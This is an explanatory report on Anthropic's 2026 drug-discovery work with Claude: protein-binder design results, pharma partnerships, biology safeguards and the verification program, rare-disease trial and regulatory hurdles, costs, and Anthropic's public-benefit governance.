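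The scientist gets charts, protein structures or a draft paper, along with the code behind each figure and the full conversation. A reviewer agent looks for wrong citations, numbers that can't be traced to a source and figures that don't match their code. It is presumably a Claude model too, so it may miss the same errors as the agent it is checking. A person still has to decide whether the data suited the question and whether the answer makes biological sense. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, said some of his analyses took about a tenth of the usual time. His group checked the results independently.

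Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5 on a small, routine task of this kind. Claude had to work out one compound's purity from a contract laboratory's raw measurements. It calculated 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. When Claude analysed a follow-up measurement, it first reported that four signals had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected the number to two. Claude finished the original analysis in under 25 minutes, while the laboratory's report had taken four days. But the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on processing for each spectrum of this type, so most of the four days was probably waiting time.

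### The August 2026 protein-design experiment

Anthropic's larger test was to design minibinders, small proteins that bind to a chosen target. A specialist traditionally needed weeks or months for each target. Newer design software has shortened the work, but someone still has to choose the programs, run them and decide which results to trust.

Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, describes how people and Claude divided these jobs. Anthropic's staff chose 16 targets and wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words on how an expert runs such a project. They didn't tell Claude which part of any target to aim for. Once a session began, they only approved access requests and restarted it after crashes. Claude did the following:

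1. It read about each target and chose the patch of surface that the binder should attach to.
2. It installed open-source design models and used them to generate shapes that might fit the patch.
3. It used other models to find chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into those shapes.
4. It predicted how well each protein would attach, then reworked the most promising ones.
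5. It ranked the results and delivered 30 designs per target.

Two Claude models took part, Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos Preview. In one format, each model worked on many targets at once for 48 hours with a $50,000 computing budget. In the other, each session covered a single target for 24 hours with a $10,000 budget. Mythos Preview worked on every target in this second format, while Opus 4.8 worked on only three.

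Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California made the proteins and measured whether they attached to their targets. Neither laboratory knew which model had produced a design or how highly Claude had ranked it. Twist tested 1,260 designs in less than three weeks, according to *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*. One target clumped together and stuck to the equipment, so Anthropic excluded it, leaving 1,320 designs against 15 targets. Of these designs, 354 attached, including at least one for each of 14 targets.

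| Model and format | Targets | Designs | Binders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 13 | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 13 | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 15 | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, one target at a time | 2 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |

The binder counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and the total of 354. Anthropic's headline range of 22% to 35% excludes the last row, which covers TNFα and an inactive form of GDF-8. TNFα is an inflammation protein that several expert groups have struggled with, and GDF-8 is a protein that limits muscle growth.

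Anthropic says a success rate of 10% to 15% is typical today, based on Proteinbase, a public collection of designs. Claude did roughly twice as well, but the comparison was not controlled, because no human team worked on the same targets with the same budget, and the designs in the collection come from different methods and targets. Claude also had earlier competition results to read, and most of its targets were proteins that designers already use as benchmarks.

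The comparison is closer for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. In a recent open competition, 9 of 245 designs attached to it, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. Adaptyv and Twist measurements can differ, but the winning entry and Claude's best design went through the same test on the same plate, and Claude's attached more than eleven times as tightly. The entrants may have had far less computing power than Claude, so the result is better evidence of what $10,000 and a good prompt can buy than of Claude's skill relative to an equally equipped expert.

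None of Claude's 90 designs clearly attached to maltose-binding protein, a large, flexible bacterial protein with a smooth, water-attracting surface that gives a binder little to attach to. A known binder worked in the same test, so the problem was with Claude's designs. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα but the generally stronger Mythos Preview did not, and Anthropic does not know why.

The cost has probably fallen since. Claude later rewrote more than 30 of the open-source models that biologists use, making them about four times as fast on average, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). If computing costs fell in proportion, the work on one target would cost about $2,500.

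### Why a binder is far from a drug

Scientists describe the strength of a binder by its dissociation constant, K_D, which is the concentration at which it occupies half of the target molecules. At any other concentration C, in the simplest case:

Share of target occupied = C ÷ (C + K_D)

Claude's best binder for RBX1 had a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar, and the competition winner's was 45 nanomolar. At 10 nanomolar, Claude's binder would occupy about 72% of the target and the winner's about 18%. A tighter binder can therefore work at a lower dose, which reduces side effects and manufacturing costs. Anthropic counts a K_D below 10 nanomolar as high affinity, and Claude reached that level for at least six of the 15 targets.

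To treat a disease, most drugs have to do more than bind to their target. They also have to block it, activate it or deliver something to it, and a protein that binds in the wrong place may do none of these. Nobody has determined the structure of any of Claude's designs bound to its target, so their binding sites are still predictions.

The kidneys quickly remove proteins as small as minibinders from the blood, and the immune system may attack them as foreign. Anthropic acknowledges that minibinders are not a standard kind of drug and that, even for an antibody, finding a strong binder is only the first step toward a drug.

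Claude made some progress towards the next step, animal testing. A drug that attaches only to the human version of a protein is hard to test in ordinary mice. The laboratories tested 233 binders on the mouse version of their target, and 130 also attached to it.

Some AI design work has gone further towards a usable medicine. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports AI-designed antibodies that attached tightly to their targets, had the physical properties of a drug and provoked little immune reaction in tests with samples from human donors. The antibodies didn't need the usual rounds of improvement. But these tests can't show whether a drug would help a patient.

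### Six partners and their own medicines

The October partnerships cover later stages too. The partners own the medicines, which are separate from Anthropic's muscular dystrophy programs. The results come from the partners and Anthropic, and most of the work is preclinical.

Comparing people who work with Claude to people who work without it shows whether Claude helped. 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、Claudeによる創薬研究の途中経過を公表 6社と共同研究、筋ジストロフィー薬は自社で開発* (2026) gives this kind of comparison in any detail only for Enveda. Comparing a new molecule to an older one shows only whether the molecule has improved.

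**Judging targets.** The Column Group, an investment firm, is setting up a company called Pleiades, where a small staff would use Claude to run many drug programs. Its first tool assesses whether a target is worth pursuing. Pleiades has tried it on 45 target-disease pairs, but 日本時事新聞 and 龙 report no success rate. Such a tool is hard to test fairly on old targets, because Claude may have read their trial results during training. New targets avoid that problem, but their results may take ten years to arrive.

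**Designing molecules.** Divergence Labs is working on a treatment for food allergy. In an allergic person, an antibody called IgE sits on immune cells and sets off a reaction when it comes into contact with the food. Divergence wants a single drug with one part that holds IgE tightly and another that pulls it off the cells. Claude worked almost autonomously for about a month and produced around 35,000 designs. Early tests found three that attach to IgE and 20 that remove it from cells. Three of the 20 seemed to remove more IgE than a standard drug does.

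That standard drug is a useful control for the molecules, but no team designed molecules without Claude for comparison. Divergence still has to combine the two parts, and each may work less well once attached to the other. Laboratories normally make only a small selection of the designs that software produces, so dividing the 23 successes by the 35,000 designs would give a misleading success rate.

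Generate Biomedicines is trying to adapt CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, add a gene for a receptor that recognises cancer, and return the cells to the body, to solid tumours. The therapy works against some blood cancers but has been much less effective against solid tumours. Six Generate scientists used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to redesign part of the added genetic instructions. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, which leaves room for other instructions.

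In laboratory tests, cells with the shorter design made about ten times as many receptors as control cells with the standard version, killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active longer. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude, since six specialists chose the problem and worked on it too.

**Improving molecules.** BigHat Biosciences combined AI with an automated laboratory before it worked with Anthropic. It wanted to improve two antibody fragments, one that finds cancer cells and one that keeps a drug in the body longer. With access to BigHat's experimental data, Claude proposed changes, and the laboratory made and tested about 1,010 versions in roughly ten weeks.

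Partway through, the results suggested that the standard measure of stability was misleading. Claude and the scientists returned to the raw data and proposed a different measure and changes to the test. This may be the most useful episode in the six partnerships, because a hundred new molecules a week are of little use if the laboratory selects them using a misleading measure.

The best version attached more than ten times as tightly as the original. The cancer-finding fragment tolerated temperatures 18°C higher, and the other fragment clumped at less than a hundredth of the original rate. These gains were measured only against the original molecules. There was no parallel run of BigHat's usual process, which might have produced similar gains, perhaps more slowly.

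**Manufacturing and regulatory documents.** Before a human trial, a company must document that each batch of its drug meets strict quality standards, and a mistake in the records can delay the trial. Enveda's manufacturing chemists spent up to 75% of their working time on paperwork. Enveda gave Claude 1,061 pages to check, and Claude found all 11 problems human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. Claude's help cut the time people spent on the review from more than 25 hours to less than three.

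This is the best-controlled of the six results, because people and Claude checked the same pages. It would be more convincing with a count of false alarms, since a system could catch every mistake by flagging everything. The seven extra problems also suggest that human review is an imperfect benchmark, and there may have been other problems that neither the reviewers nor Claude noticed.

Claude also drafted two important regulatory documents. One took four hours, compared with about three months for people, though the three months may include time when nobody was working on it. Enveda's reviewers found one minor error in the other.

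**Planning trials.** Quartz (2026) reports that Bristol Myers Squibb agreed in May 2026 to give more than 30,000 employees access to Claude. In a newer research partnership, the company has Claude assess the trial plan for an early-stage drug and estimate its chance of success. Michael Pourdehnad, who leads early clinical development in blood cancers and cell therapy, said one prompt produced a solid first analysis that would otherwise have taken days.

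The only control here is his estimate of the time. The quality of the forecast is also unknown. If Claude gives a drug a 30% chance and it fails, the forecast may still have been good. Bristol Myers Squibb would need dozens of forecasts and their outcomes to check whether drugs it gives a 30% chance succeed about 30% of the time.

### Limits on biology in the strongest models

Anthropic restricts biological research in its strongest models because the skills used to design a medicine could also help someone make a biological weapon. In August the company blocked life science research tasks in its most capable model and kept protein design out of the general release of Claude Fable 5. Its Opus models remained available for much scientific work.

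Automatic filters can also block legitimate research. A gene therapy laboratory's questions about viruses, for example, may resemble those of someone modifying a virus to cause harm. When Anthropic offered grants for rare-disease research, it told applicants that projects affected by its biology filters might qualify for exemptions.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a more general solution, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Organisations that pass a review can use Anthropic's strongest models with fewer restrictions. According to 日本時事新聞, the program lifts blocks on drug discovery and clinical development, and replaces immediate refusals with later checks. These checks may come too late to prevent harm that a refusal can stop, so safety depends heavily on vetting users properly. OpenAI also limits its life sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind, to customers it has vetted.

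The restrictions may have hindered scientists' protein design work less than one would expect. When both models worked on many targets at once, Mythos Preview found 104 binders and Opus 4.8 found 88, each from 390 designs. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. This calculation treats each design as independent, which probably makes the evidence of a difference look stronger than it is. No similar comparison exists for working on one target at a time, which gave Mythos Preview its best results.

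Anthropic's scientists can also use internal models that outsiders can't, such as the one that designed the scorpion-venom binders. If they use such models for the muscular dystrophy programs, an academic lab with the same idea and a standard subscription may not be able to match their results.

### What would carry over to a rare-disease program

Help with documents should carry over best, because a drug needs much of the same paperwork however few patients it treats. In the earlier example, the rare-disease drug spread its costs over 1,700 patients and the common-disease drug over 340,000, so the same saving would be worth 200 times as much per patient for the rare-disease drug. Anthropic says a small non-profit institute that studies extremely rare genetic diseases already uses Claude to work through FDA guidelines and draft regulatory filings.

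BigHat's kind of improvement would also transfer well, because it depends on measurements of the molecule itself, which a laboratory can produce without patients. The main obstacle is money, since a small program may not be able to pay for a thousand versions of an antibody.

日本時事新聞 reports that the outer end of Mithril's LAMA2 antibody attaches to laminin-α4, one of the chains of laminin-411. Claude could propose changes that make either end bind more tightly or keep the antibody from clumping, but neither change would repair the mesh.

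Claude should be able to design new binders for a rare disease if researchers know the shape of the target. Most of the proteins in the August experiment were well studied, and Claude had published examples to learn from. A protein that only two or three laboratories have worked on could be harder. However, Claude did find binders for 15-PGDH, which Anthropic chose partly because it was new to such competitions.

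Claude's help in judging targets may matter less for inherited diseases, where the faulty gene already narrows the choice. Where the choice is still open, Claude's ability to read papers quickly does not make up for experiments that nobody has done. When the biotech company Manifold Bio used Claude Science to choose targets, Claude ranked them by criteria that Manifold had learned from its own unpublished data. A founder starting work on a rare disease would usually lack such data.

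Trial forecasting is probably the part of Claude's work that would transfer least well to neglected diseases. For a common cancer, Claude can compare a plan with many earlier trials, and a company like Bristol Myers Squibb can add its private records. LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy has no approved drug to serve as a model, and even the number of patients is uncertain. Claude could still produce a forecast in minutes, but would have to base much of it on other diseases.

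## What stands between a result in mice and a medicine for patients

Anthropic says its muscular dystrophy treatment could be ready for human trials in late 2028 at the earliest, provided it keeps working in further tests. 日本時事新聞 gives the date as the second half of 2028, and 龙 gives it as the end of that year. The LAMA2 antibody will probably reach human trials first, because it is the only one of the two programs for which Anthropic has reported results in mice.

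The table shows the remaining steps, with rough ranges for a typical antibody. Some steps can overlap.

| Step | Usual time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the mouse experiment | 4 to 8 months | Breeding and raising the mice |
| Choosing the final molecule | 3 to 9 months | Making and testing versions |
| Manufacturing to clinical standard | 12 to 18 months | Growing cells and checking batches |
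| Safety tests in animals | 6 to 12 months | Weeks or months of dosing |
| Permission for a trial | 1 to 3 months | Documents and a 30-day FDA review |
| First trial in people | 1 to 2 years | Finding and following patients |
| Main trial | 2 to 4 years | Finding and following patients |
| Review for approval | 8 to 12 months | FDA assessment and inspections |

If the first trial began at the end of 2028 and nothing failed, approval would come between the second half of 2032 and the end of 2035. That start date leaves Anthropic about two years for the first five steps, which is tight, so it may have to pay for manufacturing before it has the repeat results from mice.

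### From mice to a first human dose

Mithril made more than one type of antibody for LAMA2 disease, and the doubling in strength reported by 日本時事新聞 came from one of them. Anthropic will have to choose one molecule before manufacturing starts. Even a small change after that could mean repeating months of tests, because regulators want evidence about the exact drug patients will receive.

Manufacturers grow antibodies in living cells, and a bispecific antibody is harder to make than an ordinary one because the cells can join the wrong halves together. Small changes in the process can also matter. Another bispecific antibody for muscular dystrophy carries its own matriglycan and would not work without enough of it. Researchers found that manganese in the cells' sugar feed strongly affected how much matriglycan the cells added.

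Safety tests come next. Laminin-α4, the outer target of Mithril's LAMA2 antibody, is also present in the walls of blood vessels throughout the body, so some of each dose may end up there. Researchers will need to check whether it harms the vessels. Healthy animals have much less laminin-α4 around their muscle fibres than patients do, so tests in healthy animals could miss a side effect that appears only in diseased muscle.

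In December 2025 the FDA proposed shortening or dropping long monkey studies for some antibodies. The proposal covered antibodies with a single target, so Mithril's may not benefit.

By the earlier figures, direct preclinical spending on a successful drug is around $12 million, which Anthropic could easily afford. The larger problem at this stage is ethical. US rules allow a trial to put children at more than slightly increased risk only if the children themselves stand to benefit. Researchers usually start with a dose too low to do much, which is hard to justify in a sick baby. They could first test the drug in healthy adults, or in adults with a mild form of the disease, and use the results to choose a starting dose for children.

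### Running a trial with very few children

A researcher on the Basel team developing a LAMA2 gene therapy told Technology Networks that Switzerland has 19 affected families. At the same rate, the United States would have about 700. A trial could enroll only some of them, because it would need children of similar age and disease severity who can travel to a specialist hospital.

Slow progression makes the shortage worse. Suppose untreated children lose an average of two points a year on a movement scale, and that individual changes have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of four points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs roughly this many children:

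Children per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect of the drug)²

A drug that completely stopped the decline would have an effect of two points after a year, so the trial would need 64 children in each group, or 128 in all. After two years the effect would be four points, and 16 per group would be enough if the spread of scores stayed the same. But children's scores tend to diverge over time, and if the standard deviation grew to six points, the trial would need 36 per group. A drug that only halved the decline would need four times as many children in every case.

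Longer trials need fewer patients, but some parents have to accept two years of placebo while their child gets weaker. One compromise is to give everyone the drug after six months or a year, which makes the trial easier to join but leaves less time to see a difference between the drug and the placebo.

Choosing what to measure is also hard. Many trials in muscle disease measure how far a patient can walk in six minutes, but children with severe LAMA2 disease never walk. Standard breathing tests require a child to blow hard on request, which most children under five can't do reliably. Young children also gain skills as they grow, so a child's score can rise even while the disease is damaging the muscles.

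UCLA's *Observation Study in Patients Age 0-5 Years With LAMA2-related Congenital Muscular Dystrophy* is a natural-history study, which follows patients without giving them a drug. Researchers in Los Angeles and elsewhere assess young children's muscles, swallowing and breathing, take blood and give out questionnaires. Studies like this can show which measurements change fast enough to be useful in a trial, and how much children with the disease differ from one another.

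Natural-history data can also stand in for a placebo group, so that every child in the trial gets the drug. But the two groups of children may differ in other ways. For example, families who join a drug trial may live nearer to a good hospital, or their children may get better breathing support than children followed five years earlier. Mithril's mouse experiment had a similar weakness, because the treated and untreated mice were tested months apart. Only a very large benefit, such as babies learning to walk when almost none had before, would make such differences unimportant.

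Anthropic may also have to compete for patients. The patient group Cure CMD has publicised the Basel gene therapy, and a child who received it could probably not join an antibody trial afterwards. But the gene therapy has not reached patients, even though its results in mice were better than Mithril's and the team has published its preclinical data and built a network of families and clinics. According to Technology Networks, the obstacles include the small number of patients, high production costs and the risks of gene therapy.

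Rare inherited diseases are easier to study in that the right patients for a drug are easier to identify. SynBioBeta lists this task among the problems on which AI has made little progress, but a genetic test largely solves it for LAMA2 disease.

### Regulatory routes open in 2026

The FDA has several ways to approve a drug for a disease with too few patients for ordinary trials, but all of them require evidence that the drug works.

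The FDA introduced a process called **Rare Disease Evidence Principles** in September 2025. Under it, a company can agree with the agency in advance that one well-controlled trial will be enough, if other evidence supports it. The trial does not have to include a placebo group. The process is for progressive genetic diseases without adequate treatments, generally with fewer than 1,000 patients in the United States. LAMA2 disease affects between about 460 and 6,800 people there, so Anthropic might have to apply for the severe form alone. The treatment must also address the genetic defect. Mithril's antibody works around the missing protein without restoring it, and the FDA would have to decide whether that counts as addressing the defect.

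The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a change in a blood test, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. For alpha-dystroglycanopathy, BridgeBio could measure the sugar chain that its drug Welgemda helps to build. Mithril's antibody bypasses the sugar chain, so measuring it would not show whether the antibody was working. For LAMA2 disease, a muscle biopsy could show that the antibody had reached the fibres, but not that it was holding them in place. Damaged muscle leaks an enzyme called creatine kinase into the blood, but the level also falls as a child loses muscle, so a lower reading could reflect either less damage or further muscle loss.

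In November 2025, the FDA's leaders described the plausible mechanism pathway, which is mainly for treatments tailored to individual patients, such as gene editing for a single child's mutation. It suits Mithril's antibody poorly because every patient would get the same drug.

The European Union's regulator has comparable options. It can recommend conditional approval while a company gathers more data, or approval under "exceptional circumstances" when a disease is so rare that the company could never gather full data.

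More ambitiously, regulators could approve a method of designing drugs. Oliver Vince, co-founder of the biotech company Basecamp Research, told pharmaphorum that Merck and Moderna's newly approved cancer vaccine has set a precedent, because an algorithm designs a different vaccine for each patient. In his view, the trial "was actually regulating the algorithm that designed the medicine". If the FDA took the same approach to bridging antibodies, safety data from a drug for one muscular dystrophy might count towards approval of a drug for another. But Merck and Moderna could test their method on many cancer patients, while Anthropic would have to gather evidence across several diseases with very few patients each.

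### What Narasimhan's forecast would save

Vas Narasimhan predicted at the June event that AI could cut drug development from about twelve years to seven or eight and raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. BioSpace reports that he was chosen for Anthropic's board by an independent trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. He knows the drug industry well from running Novartis, but he was also an Anthropic director speaking at the launch of its product.

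Shorter development saves money because a company's investment is tied up for less time. Suppose a company spends the same amount each year and could earn 10.5% a year elsewhere. If development takes twelve years, each dollar spent has cost the company an average of $1.93 by the time of approval, counting the returns it gave up. If development takes seven and a half years, each dollar has cost $1.49, which is 23% less.

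The higher success rate could save more. A company needs an average of 12.5 candidates for each approval at a success rate of 8%, and 6.25 at 16%. If the cost per candidate stayed the same, the cost per approved drug would halve.

The Decoder reports that Narasimhan expects the improvement to come from better safety predictions and better molecular properties, and is less sure about the effect of better patient selection. Safer molecules would survive early trials more often, so the company would probably pay for more phase 3 trials. In the earlier common-disease example, doubling the share of candidates that reached phase 3 cut clinical cost per approval by only about 17%, but preclinical cost per approval would halve. If preclinical work is 40% of the total cost, the total would fall by about 30%.

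| Change | Cost per approved drug (today = 100) |
|---|---|
| Development takes 7.5 years | 77 |
| Success doubles, cost per candidate unchanged | 50 |
| Success doubles, twice as many candidates reach phase 3 | 70 |
| 7.5 years, and twice as many candidates reach phase 3 | 54 |
| 7.5 years, and success doubles at no extra cost | 39 |

Narasimhan's forecast implies a saving of between 46% and 61% for a typical drug. The saving for rare diseases would probably be smaller, because about a third of their drugs already succeed in trials, leaving less room for improvement. The time saving alone would lower the break-even point in the earlier example from five patients per million to 3.9. The saving in the most optimistic row would lower it to 1.9, which is still above the lowest estimate for LAMA2 disease, 1.36.

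Other drug executives expect similar timing but are more cautious about the benefits. According to MedCity News, Chris Boerner, who runs Bristol Myers Squibb, said his company aims to use AI to cut development times by 30% and is well on its way to doing better. A 30% cut would shorten a twelve-year development process to 8.4 years. Boerner also warned against promises such as curing cancer in our lifetime.

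AI can do little to shorten the time experiments take. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and Mithril tested its mice at six weeks old, so each repeat takes at least nine weeks from mating. A safety study can last six months, and doctors have to treat a child for a year to learn whether a year of treatment makes the child stronger. Software can shorten the gaps between these steps by drafting documents, finding hospitals or spotting an error before it ruins a batch. It might also help researchers find a measurement that shows a benefit sooner, but they would first have to follow patients for long enough to learn whether that measurement predicts how patients fare later.

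### How far AI-found drugs have got

Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew (2025) that the first AI-designed drugs were just entering early trials and that it was "too early to call it". In pharmaphorum's later survey, Garry Pairaudeau, who founded the AI drug discovery company DaltonTx, said there was still no AI-designed drug on the market. Whether a drug counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. For example, software chooses the contents of Moderna's vaccine, but people invented the treatment.

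Rentosertib is the furthest along of the drugs developed with generative AI. It is Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial could find a much smaller effect. Insilico announced that it had dosed the first phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if the trial goes well.

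Insilico went from target to first human trial in a quick two and a half years, but then needed more than four and a half years to reach phase 3. Adding the investigator's estimate gives ten or eleven years from target to approval, not much less than the twelve Narasimhan gave as the norm. Insilico started with the AI of 2019, and newer models may do better, but most of those years went on human trials.

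Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, tested REC-994 as a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disorder of blood vessels in the brain that has no approved drug. The first phase 2 results showed signs of a benefit, but longer follow-up did not confirm it, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1 between 80% and 90% of the time, well above the historical average. About 40% passed phase 2, which is close to average, though the sample was small. Still, this pattern would be expected if AI had become good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties but not yet much better at picking targets. Narasimhan described the same gap.

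Mithril's programs start from known genetic faults, but even a well-designed molecule won't settle whether a bridge outside the cell does enough for patients.

### Who would pay, and at what price?

Anthropic does not appear to have said who would pay for the trials, who would make the drug, whether it would license or give away the rights, or what patients would pay. Its October plan, reported by 日本時事新聞, concerns the use of its software, Claude, in human trials, partly by working with more organisations that have drugs at that stage. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage from the company's prospectus that includes rare genetic diseases among those AI might cure, but a cure would not reach patients unless someone paid to test and manufacture it.

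Anthropic could pay for the trials itself. In the earlier example, the expected clinical cost of a rare-disease candidate was $95.9 million, or about $134 million in 2026 dollars. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds at $131 billion, about a thousand times as much.

The cost would grow if Anthropic's method worked. If all ten or twenty programs in the kind of portfolio Kauderer-Abrams imagines reached human trials, the expected clinical cost would be between $1.3 billion and $2.7 billion. Anthropic could still afford that, but a charity using the same tools could not, and might have promising candidates it had no money to test.

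Licensing the drug to an established company would bring in experience with trials and regulators. Investors fund drugs for rare muscle diseases when they expect a return. Alvarado (2026), in *Epicrispr lands $90M to advance epigenetic editing drug for rare muscle disease*, reports that one startup raised $90 million in August for a drug in an early trial. The drug treats facioscapulohumeral muscular dystrophy, which is more common than LAMA2 disease and has many other companies working on it. Investors would be harder to persuade to fund a drug for LAMA2 disease, though a priority review voucher might help. A licence would also usually let the company that buys it set the drug's price. If Novartis wanted the drug, Narasimhan would have an interest on both sides of the deal and would normally have to leave the decision to other directors.

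A non-profit developer might keep the price lower, and Tranbarger knows non-profit drug development from his time on the board of Cure Rare Disease. But a charity given the rights without money for trials would have to find funding for the most expensive part of the work.

Manufacturing would be a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Anthropic would probably hire a contract manufacturer, since there is no sign that its wet lab can make drugs to clinical standard. If patients averaged 15 kilograms and needed 20 milligrams of an antibody per kilogram every two weeks (an invented but ordinary dose), each would use about 7.8 grams a year. The 460 American patients in the lowest estimate would need about 3.6 kilograms a year, which a single run in a large tank can often supply. If that run cost $3 million, the drug would cost about $6,500 per patient per year, before testing, storage, distribution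 and safety monitoring.

With so few patients, a company would need to charge around $735,000 a year to recover all its costs, on the earlier assumptions. Most of the difference therefore depends on who pays for development. If Anthropic treated the trials as a donation, or as spending on learning how to improve Claude, it could charge far less than a normal drug company and still cover the cost of supply.

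According to pharmaphorum, Anthropic has made a similar promise that any tools from its partnership with the Gates Foundation will be free to use. Copying software costs almost nothing, but someone has to keep making an antibody for as long as patients need it. A useful commitment for the muscular dystrophy drugs would cover supply as well as price, including what happens if Anthropic loses interest or sells the programs.

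## How the choice fits Anthropic's legal purpose and stated mission

Anthropic could promise to supply its muscular dystrophy drugs at a low price, but no law requires it to. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. This allows the directors to spend money on patients who can never repay it, but doesn't require them to continue.

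### What Delaware law requires

A Delaware public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. That benefit can be any positive effect on people or communities other than the shareholders as such, including medical, scientific and technological effects. A company could therefore make treating neglected diseases its legal purpose.

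Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states on its cover that the company's purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

The directors must balance this purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The law does not specify how much weight each should get. An informed director with no personal stake in a decision meets the duty as long as some person of sound judgement would have approved it. Anthropic's board could probably defend in court either spending $300 million on a drug for 500 children or refusing to spend anything.

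At least every two years, Anthropic must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit. The statement must cover the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and the facts about how the company has done. Delaware law doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have it audited by an outside party. But Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, so the statement will go to many people and is very unlikely to stay private.

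Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they need 2% of the company's shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less. Going public therefore made it much easier to sue. In May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, a 2% stake would have cost about $19 billion. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, a shareholder needs about 24,100 shares to sue.

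A wealthy charity could buy enough shares to sue, but it would still have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, were poorly informed or had made a decision that no sensible person would defend. Patients cannot sue as patients, because directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit.

### A for-profit company with a public purpose

Anthropic's shareholders own the company and can profit from it. In the November offering, Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold $93.5 billion of stock. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must put any surplus back into its work, so The Decoder was wrong to report in June that Anthropic saw the drug programs as part of its "nonprofit mission".

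The difference matters for patients because Anthropic could pay investors out of a drug's sales, while DNDi, the non-profit developer of sleeping sickness drugs, could not. Anthropic's board could also lawfully license a muscular dystrophy drug to whichever company offered the most money.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help balance its public purpose and its commercial goals. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic, the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Medicine is not on the list, though the trust chose Vas Narasimhan of Novartis for the board.

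The trust has power over who sits on the board, but the trustees do not approve individual projects. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, through a company they set up together. Mowshowitz says the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

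This structure protects the drug programs from impatient investors, because the new shareholders do not have enough votes to replace a board that spends money on unprofitable diseases. They also could not make the board continue the programs. The programs therefore depend heavily on whether a small group of founders and directors still thinks the work is worthwhile.

### How Anthropic connects medicine to its mission

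In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published in October 2024, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He expected cures for most genetic diseases, but thought that those affecting a large share of the body's cells might be cured last. Muscular dystrophy is arguably one of these, since a treatment has to reach muscles throughout the body.

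Amodei also explained why Anthropic had talked more about AI's risks than its benefits. He argued that market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while deliberate effort could change how large the risks were. This is a reason for Anthropic to leave most drug development to others, but it does not apply to diseases that the market ignores. Amodei did not propose in the essay that Anthropic develop drugs, but if it does, his argument favors neglected diseases over profitable ones.

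When Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences a year later, it called faster scientific progress "a core part of Anthropic's public benefit mission". It planned to build tools for researchers and, eventually, AI models that could make discoveries autonomously. It wanted Claude to help with every stage from early research to commercialization, but it did not announce any drugs of its own.

In September 2026 Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that Anthropic's mission was to develop powerful AI "in such a way that benefits the world". The following month, in the notice of its planned share offering, Anthropic (2026) described itself as dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks.

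| Version of the mission | What a drug program must do to serve it |
|---|---|
| Legal purpose: develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit | Help Anthropic develop better or safer AI |
| October 2025: increase the rate of scientific progress | Speed up research, whether at Anthropic or elsewhere |
| September 2026: develop powerful AI in a way that benefits the world | Turn Claude's abilities into a benefit for patients |
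| October 2026: secure AI's benefits and mitigate its risks | Deliver a benefit that AI made possible |

A new treatment fits the three informal versions more easily than the legal one, but only the legal purpose binds the directors.

### Do the drug programs fulfil the legal purpose?

The legal purpose concerns how Anthropic develops AI, so a drug program fulfils it most directly by improving Claude. A failed antibody could serve that purpose if Anthropic used the failure to make Claude better at planning experiments, but an antibody developed without Claude's help would not, even if it saved children's lives. This fits Kauderer-Abrams's main reason for running drug programs, but neither explains why Anthropic chose neglected diseases.

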